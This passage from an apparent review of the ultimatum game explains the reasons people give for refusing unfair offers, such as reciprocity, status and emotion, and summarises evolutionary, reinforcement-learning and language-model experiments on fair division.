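Here ρ is how strongly the responder wants to reciprocate, ϑ is the intention factor, 1 − 2s is how much less the responder would get than the proposer, and 1 − s is how much the proposer loses if the responder refuses. Take a responder with ρ = 0.7 who is offered 0.2. If the proposer chose the offer freely, the left side is 0.7 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.34, and the responder refuses. If the proposer had no choice and ϑ is 0.44, the left side is about 0.15, and the same responder accepts.

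The students who answered the questionnaire were judging imaginary divisions and had no money at stake. But people also act on such judgements. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, restricted the offers that proposers could make and found that responders refused the same offer more often when the proposer could have made a friendlier one. No model based only on final payoffs can produce this result, because the final payoffs were the same.

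Random offers remove the proposer's intention. In Sally Blount's *When social outcomes aren't fair* (1995), responders accepted unequal splits more often when a computer had drawn them at random than when another participant had chosen them, but they still refused some of the random ones. In a related experiment from 2000, Falk and colleagues also found that some players punished unfair offers that came from a random draw. Falk and Fischbacher conclude that reciprocity is weaker without intentions but does not disappear. Dislike of inequality is the natural explanation for the remaining refusals and punishment.

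Responders also refuse low offers less often when they believe they are playing against a computer, according to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*. Alan Sanfey and colleagues reported this in a 2003 brain-scanning experiment. A computer opponent tests the role of intentions less cleanly than a random draw between two people, because if nobody receives the computer's share, no other person is ahead, and a responder who dislikes inequality has no reason to refuse either.

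These experiments don't show that people will accept low offers from AI negotiators. A shop's sales agent works for an owner who keeps the money and may have told it to bargain hard. A customer who knows this can blame the owner for a low offer, and refusing it still loses the owner a sale.

To refuse an offer out of reciprocity, an AI responder would need a model of the other side's intentions. Suppose a shop asks $100 for a lamp. It may charge everyone $100 because its costs have risen, or it may charge others $70 and ask this buyer for more because it guesses the buyer is rich. A reciprocal agent would treat the two cases differently, so it would have to find out what the shop charges other people and judge why this price is higher. It would also need a disposition to punish the shop for its unkindness, since an agent could understand the shop's motive and still buy the lamp.

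### Protecting one's standing

A low offer can also be insulting. A proposer who offers $1 presumably expects the responder to take it, so the offer reveals a low opinion of the responder, as *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* points out. The responder may refuse the offer to reject that opinion, whatever happens to the proposer's money.

The impunity game tests this idea because the proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses, so a reciprocal responder has no reason to refuse. Refusing also increases inequality. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s), while refusing is worth −α(1 − s), because the responder gets nothing and the proposer keeps 1 − s. Accepting is better by s(1 + α), which is positive for every α and grows with α, so the people who dislike inequality most have the strongest reason to accept.

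In three studies by the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues, reported in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), responders still refused 30 to 40 per cent of unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the standard game. The rate was similar in a private version, in which the proposer never learned of the refusal. Refusals in the private version cannot have been messages to the proposer, so if these people were protecting their standing, it was their standing in their own eyes.

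Yamagishi's group supported this reading with further experiments in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (2012). If refusals came from a general preference for fairness, people who refuse low offers should also treat others well. But refusing did not correlate with generosity in the dictator game, repaying trust or cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. Participants' answers to questions afterwards suggested that they refused because they did not want an inferior status imposed on them. People's accounts of their own motives are weak evidence, but the lack of correlation is a real problem for the fairness explanation.

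*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) later found that responders refused 33.3 per cent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5 per cent in the impunity game. Participants played 48 rounds, half under each set of rules, with a new random pairing each time. Proposers could offer either an even split or 20 per cent, and only responders knew which rules applied. Unfair offers were therefore equally common in both games, and responders had no reason to expect better treatment in one than in the other.

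Researchers disagree about why the results differ so much. Bolton and Zwick had also found very few refusals in an earlier impunity experiment. Yamagishi's group attributed this to instructions that avoided the words "accept" and "reject", but Buskens and colleagues used those words and still found few refusals, so wording probably doesn't explain the difference. Buskens's group suggests that the preset offers in some of Yamagishi's studies made participants doubt that a real proposer's money was at stake. Such doubt could have distorted the comparison between the games, but it does not explain why people gave up their own money. Repetition alone does not remove the effect either. In *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game*, responders played ten rounds and refused about 45 per cent of unfair offers, though the study had only fifteen responders.

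The refusal rate in the impunity game was about half the rate in the standard game in Yamagishi's studies, and about a fifth in the Buskens experiment. If whatever makes people refuse in the impunity game operates equally in the standard game, then something other than hurting the proposer or reducing inequality accounts for between a fifth and a half of ordinary refusals. The higher figure comes from designs that Buskens and colleagues have good reasons to question. But people in the Buskens experiment still refused some unfair offers in the impunity game, where the inequity and reciprocity models predict no refusals.

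Refusing money out of concern for standing may also be more deliberate than simply taking offence. *Perceived relative social status and cognitive load influence acceptance of unfair offers* reports an experiment in which some responders had to keep their minds on another task. The distraction affected how often they accepted unfair offers from a high-status proposer, but not from a low-status one. The researchers conclude that people refuse as a deliberate strategy, putting their social position ahead of a short-term gain.

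An AI agent with this motive would need some idea of its own or its principal's rank, and would have to treat a bad deal as lowering it. A company might reasonably want such an agent if suppliers would otherwise learn that it accepts any price. But the company's reason would be future income, and an agent that cared only about that would accept a low offer when nobody could find out. To behave like the people in the private impunity game, it would have to give up money even then.

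### Emotion and expectations

Low offers make people angry, and some researchers think the anger causes the refusals. Sanfey and colleagues found that activity in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with negative emotion, was higher in people who refused more often. The fifteen people scanned while playing the impunity game also showed activity there when they faced and refused unfair offers. Yamagishi's group argues that anger commits people to refusing even when they gain nothing by it, and that over time this earns them a reputation for being hard to exploit.

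Buskens and colleagues separated anger from behaviour more directly. Participants reported more anger at unfair offers in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game, but refused far fewer of them. The anger was mild, averaging 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4, and participants reported it only afterwards. But sensors on their faces gave a similar result, since unfair offers made people frown and frowning did not predict refusal. A brain signal about a quarter of a second after the offer, which researchers associate with violated expectations, predicted refusal better.

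Expectations could also help explain why responders in different societies refuse different offers. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* tests inequity aversion against a model in which people dislike offers that fall short of what they expected. In that model, a Machiguenga responder and a student in Pittsburgh could be equally sensitive to disappointment and still respond differently to an offer of 20 per cent, because only the student expected more. An AI agent built on this model would need a forecast of the usual offer. If it updated the forecast from its own dealings, a seller could gradually teach it to accept less.

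## When does fairness pay an agent that cares only about its own payoff?

A responder who isn't angered by a low offer and doesn't mind getting less than the other player may still earn more by refusing it. Theorists have studied when this happens by simulating populations of players. Each player follows a simple rule, and rules that earn more become more common because successful players have more offspring or others imitate them. The same mathematics can describe a developer who tries many versions of an agent and keeps those that earn the most.

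### What proposers can find out

In *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) modeled players who each offer p as proposer, accept no less than q as responder, and play both roles equally often.

Suppose everyone offers and demands 40 per cent, and nobody can see how others behaved in the past. A newcomer who also offers 40 per cent but would accept 10 earns as much as everyone else, because nobody makes an offer that low. Such players can therefore become common by chance. A proposer who offers 10 per cent keeps 90 if the responder accepts, compared with a certain 60 from the usual offer, so low offers pay once more than two thirds of responders would accept them. Anyone who still demands 40 per cent then loses deals, and both offers and demands fall. In the simulations, they ended up close to zero. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*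 likewise finds that selection alone leads responders to accept any positive amount.

The result changes if proposers sometimes learn that a responder has accepted 10 per cent and then offer that person less. If the average offer to such responders falls from 40 per cent to 35, they lose 5 points a game by being willing to accept little, so q no longer drifts down. This happens even if proposers only rarely get this information. But a population that already offers and demands little may stay that way even with this information. In a simplified version where players either offer and demand little or offer and demand 40 per cent, the 40 per cent players take over if they start as more than 35 per cent of the population, and die out if they start as less.

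Nowak and his co-authors also simulated 100 players with the full range of strategies. Each accepted deal became known to a fraction w of the population. Proposers offered the smaller of their usual share and the lowest amount they knew the responder had accepted, and occasionally tried a slightly lower offer. As w rose, both the usual offer p and the minimum acceptable share q approached one half, even though no two players needed to meet twice.

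The even split depends partly on Nowak and colleagues' assumption that p + q is at most 1, which means nobody demands more as a responder than they would keep as a proposer. Without this limit, a proposer who knows q exactly has to meet it, so the responder in effect sets the offer. Both p and q then rise towards 1, and the proposer gives away nearly everything. Information about past deals strengthens the responder, but it doesn't by itself favour equality.

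*Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (2014) objects that reputation doesn't directly create a preference for high offers. When players alternate roles, any split that everyone accepts gives each player half of the money on average, whether the usual offer is 5 per cent or 50. This is true of the population as a whole, which gains nothing from becoming fairer. But a rule spreads because it earns more than its rivals, and a responder known for accepting low offers earns less than one known for refusing them.

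### Mistakes and chance

Responders can also keep refusing low offers without any records when such offers are rare, as *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) showed. Suppose one proposer in fifty offers $10 out of $100 and the rest offer $25. A responder who would refuse the $10 loses only 20 cents a game on average, so there is little pressure to change. The proposer has much more at stake. If more than a sixth of responders would refuse $10, offering it earns less on average than the $75 a proposer keeps by offering $25.

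Gale and his co-authors simulated separate populations of proposers and responders, who divided 40 units. At the start, all offers and minimum acceptable offers were equally common. A small fraction of each population misread the game and learned behaviour that suited some other situation. When 1 per cent of each population did this, the usual offer settled at 7 units. It settled at 9 units, or 22.5 per cent, when 1 per cent of responders and 0.1 per cent of proposers misread the game, and at 3 units when those rates were reversed.

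Gale and colleagues argue that responders would make more mistakes, because players are less careful when less is at stake. When they built this into the simulation, the offer settled at 9 units in all sixteen settings tested. They warn against taking that number seriously, since different kinds of mistake produce different offers. They also expect play to reach the textbook outcome in the extremely long run.

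People don't seem to settle at 20 per cent either. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) cites an experiment by Avrahami and colleagues in which players met a new partner each round and quickly converged on offering and demanding equal shares. A software agent that rarely sees a low offer in training gets little feedback on how to answer one, so it may keep refusing such offers.

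Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, gave chance a larger role. In their simulations of 100 players, higher-earning rules spread only somewhat more often than others, and players occasionally switch to a random new rule. These conditions produce fairness, for reasons that depend on how often new rules appear.

If new rules are rare, at most two compete at any time. Suppose one type offers and demands 40 per cent and the other 20. When the fairer type proposes, it keeps 60 and the other gets 40. When the other type proposes, the fairer one refuses and neither gets anything. The fairer type therefore earns more when the two meet. A type that offers and demands more, up to half, earns more than a wider range of rivals but by a smaller margin, and the best compromise is to offer and demand one third.

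If new rules appear constantly, every kind of opponent is present at once. A responder then does best to accept everything, while a proposer does best to offer half, because many opponents refuse less. Between these extremes, the most common strategy when selection is very weak is

p = (1 + Nu)/(4 + 2Nu) and q = 1/(2 + Nu),

where N is the number of players and u is the chance that a replaced player gets a random new rule. The formula applies when Nu is above 1. With 100 players and a 2 per cent chance, Nu is 2, so the most common strategy offers 37.5 per cent and demands 25. This is close to the human averages of 41.5 and 27.1 per cent that Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, take from several meta-analyses. But as selection grows stronger, both numbers fall towards zero.

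Rand and colleagues also tested the idea on 140 people recruited online, who played for 40 cents. Participants who found it hard to tell which people around them were successful offered more and demanded more. Those who thought first impressions were unreliable offered more but didn't demand more. Both results match the model's predictions, though the questions only roughly measure the strength of selection and the rate of new rules.

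Schank and Miller doubt that selection would be weak for something as important to survival as dividing food. In their model, people live in groups and must wait a minimum time between births, so getting extra food doesn't bring the next child any sooner. Generous offers, and minimums well below them, evolved only when the model had both groups and waiting times. Software has no similar waiting time, since a developer can copy it at any moment. A developer can also compare versions over millions of games, which makes selection strong. Chance is therefore a weaker reason to expect fairness from agents chosen for their payoff than from people.

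### How a population settles on one division

Many bargains have no single proposer. In the Nash demand game, both sides name a share at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than the total, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. If all landlords ask for 70 per cent of the harvest and all tenants ask for 30, nobody gains by changing their own demand. The same is true of any other split of the whole harvest.

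In 1993 Peyton Young published a model of how a population settles on one of these conventions. Each player looks at a sample of recent demands by the other side and chooses the best reply, but occasionally makes a random error. A convention lasts until a run of errors leads enough players to expect something different. In the very long run, the population spends most of its time at the division that errors are least likely to upset. If the two sides are alike and see equally large samples, that division is an even split. A side that sees less tends to get less, because a few high demands can dominate a small sample and lead a player to settle for a smaller share.

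*The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) describes an experiment by Edoardo Gallo that tested a version of this model. Six buyers repeatedly divided 17 units with a computerised seller. The seller chose the best reply to a sample of past demands 95 per cent of the time and made a random demand otherwise, and the buyers knew this. In 11 of 13 trials, at least five of the six buyers settled on the same demand. These demands ranged from 9 to 14 units, so the seller could get at most 8, which is less than half. Buyers who received more information about the seller's past demands asked for about 10 per cent more than buyers in a sparser network. People who know how a program works can evidently push it into accepting less than half if it only reacts to recent demands, although the experiment had no human seller for comparison.

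The division that lasts longest in Young's 1993 model is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $100, and if the talks fail, Ann will get $20 from someone else and Ben will get nothing. If Ann's share is x, the product is (x − 20)(100 − x), which is largest at x = 60. Ann therefore gets $60 and Ben $40, whereas they would get $50 each if neither had an alternative.

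Patience can also move the split away from half. In Ariel Rubinstein's model, the two sides take turns to make offers, and each round of delay makes the money worth less to them. Suppose neither has an alternative, but a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents to Ann today and only 80 cents to Ben. Let a be Ann's share when she proposes and b be Ben's share when he does. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other side indifferent to waiting, so

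1 − a = 0.8b and 1 − b = 0.9a.

Solving these gives a ≈ 0.71. Ann proposes to keep about $71, and Ben accepts at once. If both were as patient as Ann, she would keep only about $53, slightly more than half because she proposes first. A researcher therefore has to know both principals' alternatives and deadlines before treating an uneven deal between AI agents as evidence of greed or weakness.

The kinds of errors players make can also affect the outcome. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* compares several versions of this sort of model. If players deviate deliberately in their own favour, with every such deviation equally likely, the population settles on the Nash solution. If they are also less likely to make deviations that would lose them more, it settles on equal gains. The two solutions give the same division when both sides value each dollar equally, but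 they can differ when the parties care about different things, such as price and delivery date. Software also may not experiment or err the way people do.

### Agents that learn from reward

In the models above, rules spread through a population. Reinforcement learners instead change their own behaviour in response to reward. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, simulated pairs of such learners playing the ultimatum game repeatedly. The learners used Q-learning, in which each kept a table of the reward it expected, now and later, from each action after each possible combination of the two players' last moves. It usually took the action with the highest estimate, then updated that estimate. Proposers could offer 30, 50 or 80 per cent, and responders chose their minimum acceptable offer from the same three numbers.

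The two settings that mattered most were the learning rate α, which sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ, which sets how much a reward in the next round counts compared with one now. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, most pairs settled on offering and demanding half, though the reward included nothing for fairness. With γ = 0.1, they settled on 30 per cent. A high α made behaviour erratic because new experience overwrote what the learners had learned about what worked.

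The path to a fair split usually began with the responder accepting 30 per cent. The responder then raised its minimum to half, and the deal failed. If the proposer raised its offer in response, both kept earning and had no reason to change. If it did not, the responder went back to accepting 30 per cent, and that also became stable. Identical pairs could therefore settle into different conventions.

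A responder who refuses 30 per cent once loses 0.3 but can gain an extra 0.2 in every later round. If a single refusal is enough to raise the offer, refusing leaves the responder better off when γ is above 0.6. In one of the simulated settings with γ = 0.6, fair and unfair outcomes were equally common. As this reasoning suggests, nearly all pairs became fair when the low offer was only 10 per cent, because the responder lost little by refusing it and could gain a lot, compared with only about half when it was 45 per cent.

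These learners are far simpler than commercial agents. They could choose from only three offers, one of them exactly half, so a proposer could not test whether 40 per cent would be accepted. Zheng's team also measured behaviour after 100 million rounds, far more than any two firms will play. But the result did not depend on learners taking turns in the two roles, and it also appeared among 50 learners arranged in a line, each playing with its neighbours. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes another study in which Q-learners on a grid became fairer than players who imitated successful neighbours.

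Rewarding agents for fairness can make responders willing to accept less. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, gave both learners a bonus whenever their payoffs were equal. Without the bonus, proposers offered half about 85 per cent of the time, and responders set their minimum at half about as often. With a moderate bonus, proposers always offered half, but responders more often set their minimum at 30 per cent than at 50. They no longer needed a high minimum because the proposer's own bonus kept offers high. If such a responder later met a proposer trained only for money, it would probably accept 30 per cent, at least until it had learned to refuse again. Training agents to be fair to one another may therefore leave them exploitable by agents without that training.

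### Norms that people inherit

All these models start from payoffs, but Joseph Henrich and his colleagues explain fairness as part of a group's culture. On their account, people learn norms from the community they grow up in. Institutions such as markets and world religions help maintain norms of fair dealing with strangers, and groups with such norms can trade and cooperate on a larger scale. People bring these norms into an anonymous experiment without working out whether following them will increase their payoff.

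Some of the field evidence fits this account better than it fits the payoff models. The Au and Gnau refused generous offers, which fits their local customs about gifts, and Rand and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover such societies. The Achuar and Quichua of Ecuador faced the same responders but made very different offers, so at least one group was not simply choosing the offer that earned most.

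Differences between societies don't settle the matter, because chance can produce them too. In Young's models, groups that seldom interact can adopt different conventions even in identical circumstances. A better test is to change the incentives and see how quickly behaviour follows, since inherited norms should change slowly. In the early 1960s, for instance, the United States let people retire at 62 with about the same expected benefits as at 65, but 65 remained an especially common retirement age until well into the 1990s.

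The two explanations can also be combined, because selection for money can produce preferences for things other than money. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007), in *Reciprocity*, modelled a population in which preferences evolve and only material success determines which ones spread. Each player had to have the same preferences in the ultimatum game and the dictator game. A strong preference for reciprocity evolved, with little concern for equality itself. An agent that learned to refuse offers because refusing raised its payoff might likewise keep refusing when it no longer does.

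An agent trained only for payoff can learn only from the opponents it trains against. A language model learns from the writing of many communities, so it may learn their norms without the institutions that maintain them.

### Conditions to check in AI agents

The models suggest five features of an AI market that a researcher or regulator could examine before predicting whether agents will refuse low offers.

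| Condition | What to check | Refusing is more likely to pay if |
|---|---|---|
| Visible records | Can proposers see what an agent has accepted before? | Many later proposers can |
| Repeated dealing | How many deals will follow, and does the agent's training count them? | There are many and training counts them |
| Stable identity | Can an agent return under a new name? | It can't |
| Copying and replacement | Do copies share a record, and how do developers choose which version to keep? | They share one and developers count the earnings of all copies |
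| Population mix | How many responders refuse low offers, and how many accept anything? | Enough refuse to influence what proposers offer |

Suppose an agent refuses a $20 offer, and later proposers who can see its record offer $10 more as a result. The agent recovers the $20 after two deals if every later proposer can see the record, but only after about 20 deals if one in ten can. The record need not include refusals, because proposers in Nowak's model learn only about accepted deals. A shop that can look up an agent's past purchase prices therefore has the relevant information.

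Repeated dealing matters only if the agent takes later deals into account. If a firm buys from the same supplier every week but trains its agent on the result of each negotiation separately, the agent's γ is effectively zero. An agent also loses less by refusing an offer if the talks can continue. In *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game* (2014), fairness evolved without reputation when players chose with some randomness and could continue after a refusal.

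AI agents can change accounts and run as many copies, which creates problems that hardly arise among people. An agent that can leave its record behind by opening a new account has little reason to protect that record by refusing bad deals. But if sellers can recognise a model, a bad deal accepted by one copy may lower the offers to all the others. A shopper whose agent refuses a one-off offer of $20 then loses the $20, while other customers of the same developer receive better offers. The shopper would therefore prefer an agent that accepts, while the developer may prefer one that refuses. A seller might also obtain a copy of the buyer's model and test it privately to find the lowest offer it accepts, which would help an agent that firmly refuses low offers and hurt one that accepts anything.

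What a proposer offers a stranger depends on the mix of players in the population. Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*, found that altruistic players hold back the evolution of fairness and spiteful ones promote it. Altruists probably do this by making low offers safe, as the players who would accept 10 per cent do in Nowak's model. A market full of agreeable assistants could therefore become less fair than one with some stubborn agents. When proposers can't tell responders apart, a single agent that refuses an offer loses the deal without changing later offers, but a developer whose agents make up a third of all buyers could change what every buyer is offered.

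## Do language models reject unfair offers?

Language models usually accept low offers when the alternative is nothing, but a few accept only offers of nearly half or more, and the minimum a given model accepts can vary widely with the prompt. As proposers, some models offer almost nothing and others offer most of the money. In these experiments, a researcher describes the game in a few sentences and the model answers with an offer, a minimum or a decision, but no real money is paid.

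### Six models, from $10 to $10,000

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested GPT-5 mini and five open models that can run on a laptop. The sum to be split was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. Araujo and Uhlig ran each combination about 50 times per model, each time in a new conversation. When the model was the responder, they asked it for the lowest share worth accepting.

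The table gives the averages over all settings. The last column gives α, the Fehr-Schmidt weight on being behind, calculated from each minimum s as α = s/(1 − 2s). The human figures are averages that Schank and Miller took from meta-analyses.

| Model | Mean offer | Mean minimum acceptable offer | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
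| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |
| People | 41.5% | 27.1% | 0.59 |

Four of the six models would accept less than people do on average. By these values, GPT-5 mini would give up a dollar only if the proposer lost more than $430, while Mistral would do so if the proposer lost $1.14. The models' values cover about the same range that Fehr and Schmidt assumed for a human population.

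But the averages can mislead. Llama 3.2 usually demanded at least half, but accepted very little when it played for itself against another AI. An α of 1.3 describes neither case, and no finite α produces a demand for exactly half.

Most of the models offered a smaller share when the sum was larger. Each tenfold increase in the sum lowered the average offer by about 5 percentage points for DeepSeek and Mistral, 9 for Llama 3.3 and 13 for Llama 3.2. GPT-5 mini's offers barely changed, and Gemma's rose by about 6 points. Llama 3.2's average offer fell from about 83 per cent of $10 to 44 per cent of $10,000, compared with a fall of less than 6 points in the human data.

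Minimum acceptable offers also fell as the sum grew for DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama 3.2, as human refusals do. Llama 3.3's minimum rose when it played for itself against another AI. Based on the fitted values, it would accept 25 cents out of $10 but refuse $5,000 out of $10,000.

Who was playing often affected offers more than the sum at stake. Llama 3.3 offered about 72 points less when advising a person than when playing for itself. DeepSeek offered people 27 points more than it offered AIs. Llama 3.2, GPT-5 mini and Mistral also offered people more, while Gemma offered them 24 points less. Together, the sum and the identities of both players explained at least 84 per cent of the variation in offers for four of the models, but only 29 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 14 per cent for Mistral.

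### Why some models give away more than half

Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three patterns. In "Spock mode", the model reasons backwards from the responder's choice and offers or accepts very little. In "human mode", it offers a roughly even split and refuses low offers. In "altruistic mode", it gives the other side well over half. One model could show all three patterns in different settings.

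The models that made altruistic offers mostly explained them as a way to avoid a refusal. Mistral, for example, advised a person with $10 to keep $1 and give an AI $9, because the AI would then be likely to accept. Araujo and Uhlig first suggested that training on human feedback had made some models too polite to bargain for profit, but their revised abstract describes these offers as a response to the risk of refusal.

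If that is the motive, the models are bad at judging the risk. Human responders almost always accept an even split, and Mistral itself demanded slightly less than half on average. Some explanations also contained plain errors, such as calling the game zero-sum or calling a very generous split a Nash equilibrium. A dictator game would help separate generosity from misplaced caution, but Araujo and Uhlig did not run one.

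They also estimated how much money the proposers gave up. They assumed that a human responder accepts 25 per cent or more and refuses anything less, so a proposer dividing $100 can keep at most $75. A proposer who offers $50 forgoes a third of that, and one who offers $7 forgoes all of it. For AI responders, they used the average minimum that the same model had stated in the matching setting.

By this measure, the loss ranged from 8 per cent, for GPT-5 mini playing for itself against another AI, to 100 per cent, for DeepSeek advising a person who was dealing with an AI. DeepSeek failed to predict what it would accept itself. It recommended an offer of about 10 per cent, but as a responder facing a person it demanded between 13 and 27 per cent, depending on the sum.

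Some of the other large losses come from the method. GPT-5 mini lost 96 per cent in the same setting, although its offers and its stated minimums both averaged just under 1 per cent. Many of its offers probably counted as refused because they fell short of the minimum by a fraction of a per cent. The fixed cut-off for people also exaggerates the loss from fair offers. An even split earns only a sixth less than the best average payoff against the mix of responders that Fehr and Schmidt assumed.

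### Are newer models closer to people?

Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. These consumer products behaved much more alike than the six earlier models had. In results published in June 2026, all five offered between 30 and 47 per cent on average, and Gu found none of the extreme patterns.

The products offered people 4 to 25 percentage points more than they offered AIs. They also raised their minimum acceptable offer by 11 to 26 points when acting for a person. Because a minimum cannot be below zero, every product must have demanded at least 11 per cent for a person. Their minimums fell as the sum being split grew. Gu estimates that the products gave up 25 to 63 per cent of the available payoff, so they were not maximising it.

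Gu concludes that successive rounds of training on human feedback have made models behave as if they were human. The comparison with Araujo and Uhlig cannot establish this, because the earlier models had also gone through post-training. Those models also differ from the consumer products in size and age, and a product usually adds hidden instructions to each conversation. Gu's abstract names the products but not the model versions. To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to ask one model the same question both inside and outside its product, and then ask it of successive models outside any product.

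Polachek and colleagues come closer to the second of these tests. In April 2026, they reported results for ten models, all given the instructions Andersen's team wrote to encourage low offers in Indian villages. They queried each model 150 times in each condition, with sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and also ran a dictator version. The offers in the table are averages for sums up to 20,000 rupees.

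| Proposer | Mean ultimatum offer | Gave less as a dictator? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the largest sum |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| Villagers in India | 19% | Not tested |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

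Newer models from the same developer tended to offer more. Gemini's offers rose from 2 to 38 per cent between versions, and those of OpenAI's models rose from 23 per cent for GPT-4 to 45 per cent for GPT-5.1. The wording was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the rise. The rise gives Gu's account some support, although new versions differ in more than their post-training.

GPT-5.1's offer of 45 per cent is close to the usual human average of 40, but villagers who read the same instructions offered only 19. They may have acted on the hint about low offers, while the model kept to an almost even split.

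The effects of prompts and model versions are also hard to separate across studies. GPT-5 mini offered 7.5 per cent in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, although the short prompt contained no arguments for low offers. GPT-5.1 offered six times as much under a prompt that included such arguments. The two models differ in size and training, so the gap could come from the model, the prompt or both.

The dictator results make the offers harder to interpret. Five of the ten models gave more when the other player couldn't refuse, whereas fear of refusal would lead them to give less. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models didn't understand the threat. The wording may have contributed, because the case for low offers is longer in the ultimatum prompt than in the dictator prompt.

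DeepSeek-R1 showed clearer signs of strategy. It gave almost nothing in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, its most common offer was one rupee, though it often offered more. Its written reasoning covered how little it could offer without being refused and what proposers in published experiments usually do.

### When the model faces an actual offer

A model's stated minimum may differ from what it would do with an offer in front of it, as people's stated minimums do.

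In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) told 17 open models that another person proposed to keep €32 of €40 and give them €8. The models accepted 80 per cent of the time. In a German experiment with the same offer, 81 per cent of 2,087 people accepted.

This close match is mostly a coincidence of averaging across different models. Five of the models always accepted, while an uncensored version of Llama 2 accepted only 20 per cent of the time. The prompts also assigned the models personalities ranging from cooperative to ruthless, so the 80 per cent does not describe how they behave by default. The human figure varies too, and students in other experiments refuse such offers much more often.

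In a smaller test, GPT-5.1 accepted the €8 offer every time, whatever personality it was assigned. This is the most direct evidence here on a recent commercial model, and it fits GPT-5 mini's stated minimum of close to zero. The test covered only one size of offer, so GPT-5.1 might still refuse €1.

The personalities changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The word "fairness" appeared in 89 per cent of explanations at the cooperative end of the scale and 9 per cent at the ruthless end. Acceptance rose from 69 per cent to 92 per cent in the middle of the scale, then fell to 75 per cent. The prompt asked for the decision before the justification, so the written justification could not have caused the decision. Araujo and Uhlig asked for the reason first, which lets the text influence the number that follows, but the stated reason still may not be the real cause.

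In November 2025, *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* reported a fitted α of about 0.45 and β of about 0.54 for Google's Gemma-7B. In humans, α is usually the larger. An α of 0.45 should make a responder refuse offers below 24 per cent of the total, but Gemma accepted essentially any positive offer.

The explanation is probably that the sums were only 2 to 10 units and offers had to be whole numbers. If 1 unit is treated as the lowest acceptable offer, the estimated α is 0.125 when the sum is 10 but 1 when the sum is 3. A responder that accepted every positive offer would have an average estimated α of about 0.34 over sums of 3 to 10, even if it cared nothing about inequality. The β estimate is also doubtful, because it comes from ultimatum offers, which a selfish proposer may raise to avoid refusal.

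*Induced emotion.* In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen3-4B sad or disgusted before it answered unfair offers. They either described the emotion in the prompt or altered the model's internal activity in a direction associated with it. This made the model refuse more often, as sadness and disgust do in people. The model could have learned how sad or disgusted people behave from human writing, so it need not feel anything to respond this way.

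Prompted emotions often had extreme effects in the study's other tasks. For example, the model never chose to gamble when the prompt included even mild fear. Without an emotional prompt, it mostly chose whichever gamble or sure payment was worth more on average. An agent's willingness to refuse an offer could therefore depend on unrelated emotional text in its conversation.

*Assigned beliefs and reasoning about the partner.* *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,700 games in which pairs of agents divided $10. The researchers used six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, and told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless. A refusal led to another offer, for up to five rounds, so refusing was a way to ask for more and cost nothing until the last round.

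Two fair agents always reached a deal, and two greedy ones did so 94 per cent of the time. Greedy proposers got 60 to 64 per cent of the money on average, less than the 70 per cent the researchers had expected. According to a correction from October 2026, these agents chose a greedy strategy for 896 of 899 opening offers, as instructed, but their demands were moderate. Yadav and colleagues suspect that cooperative post-training limited these demands, but they did not test models without it.

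Some agents also had to infer what their partner believed, wanted and intended. This seemed to bring their play closer to the shares that the researchers considered normal for greedy, fair and selfless people, but most of the effect disappeared when the analysis accounted for dependence between the games. There is little evidence so far that inferring a partner's thoughts makes a model bargain more like a person.

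### Punishing unfairness towards someone else

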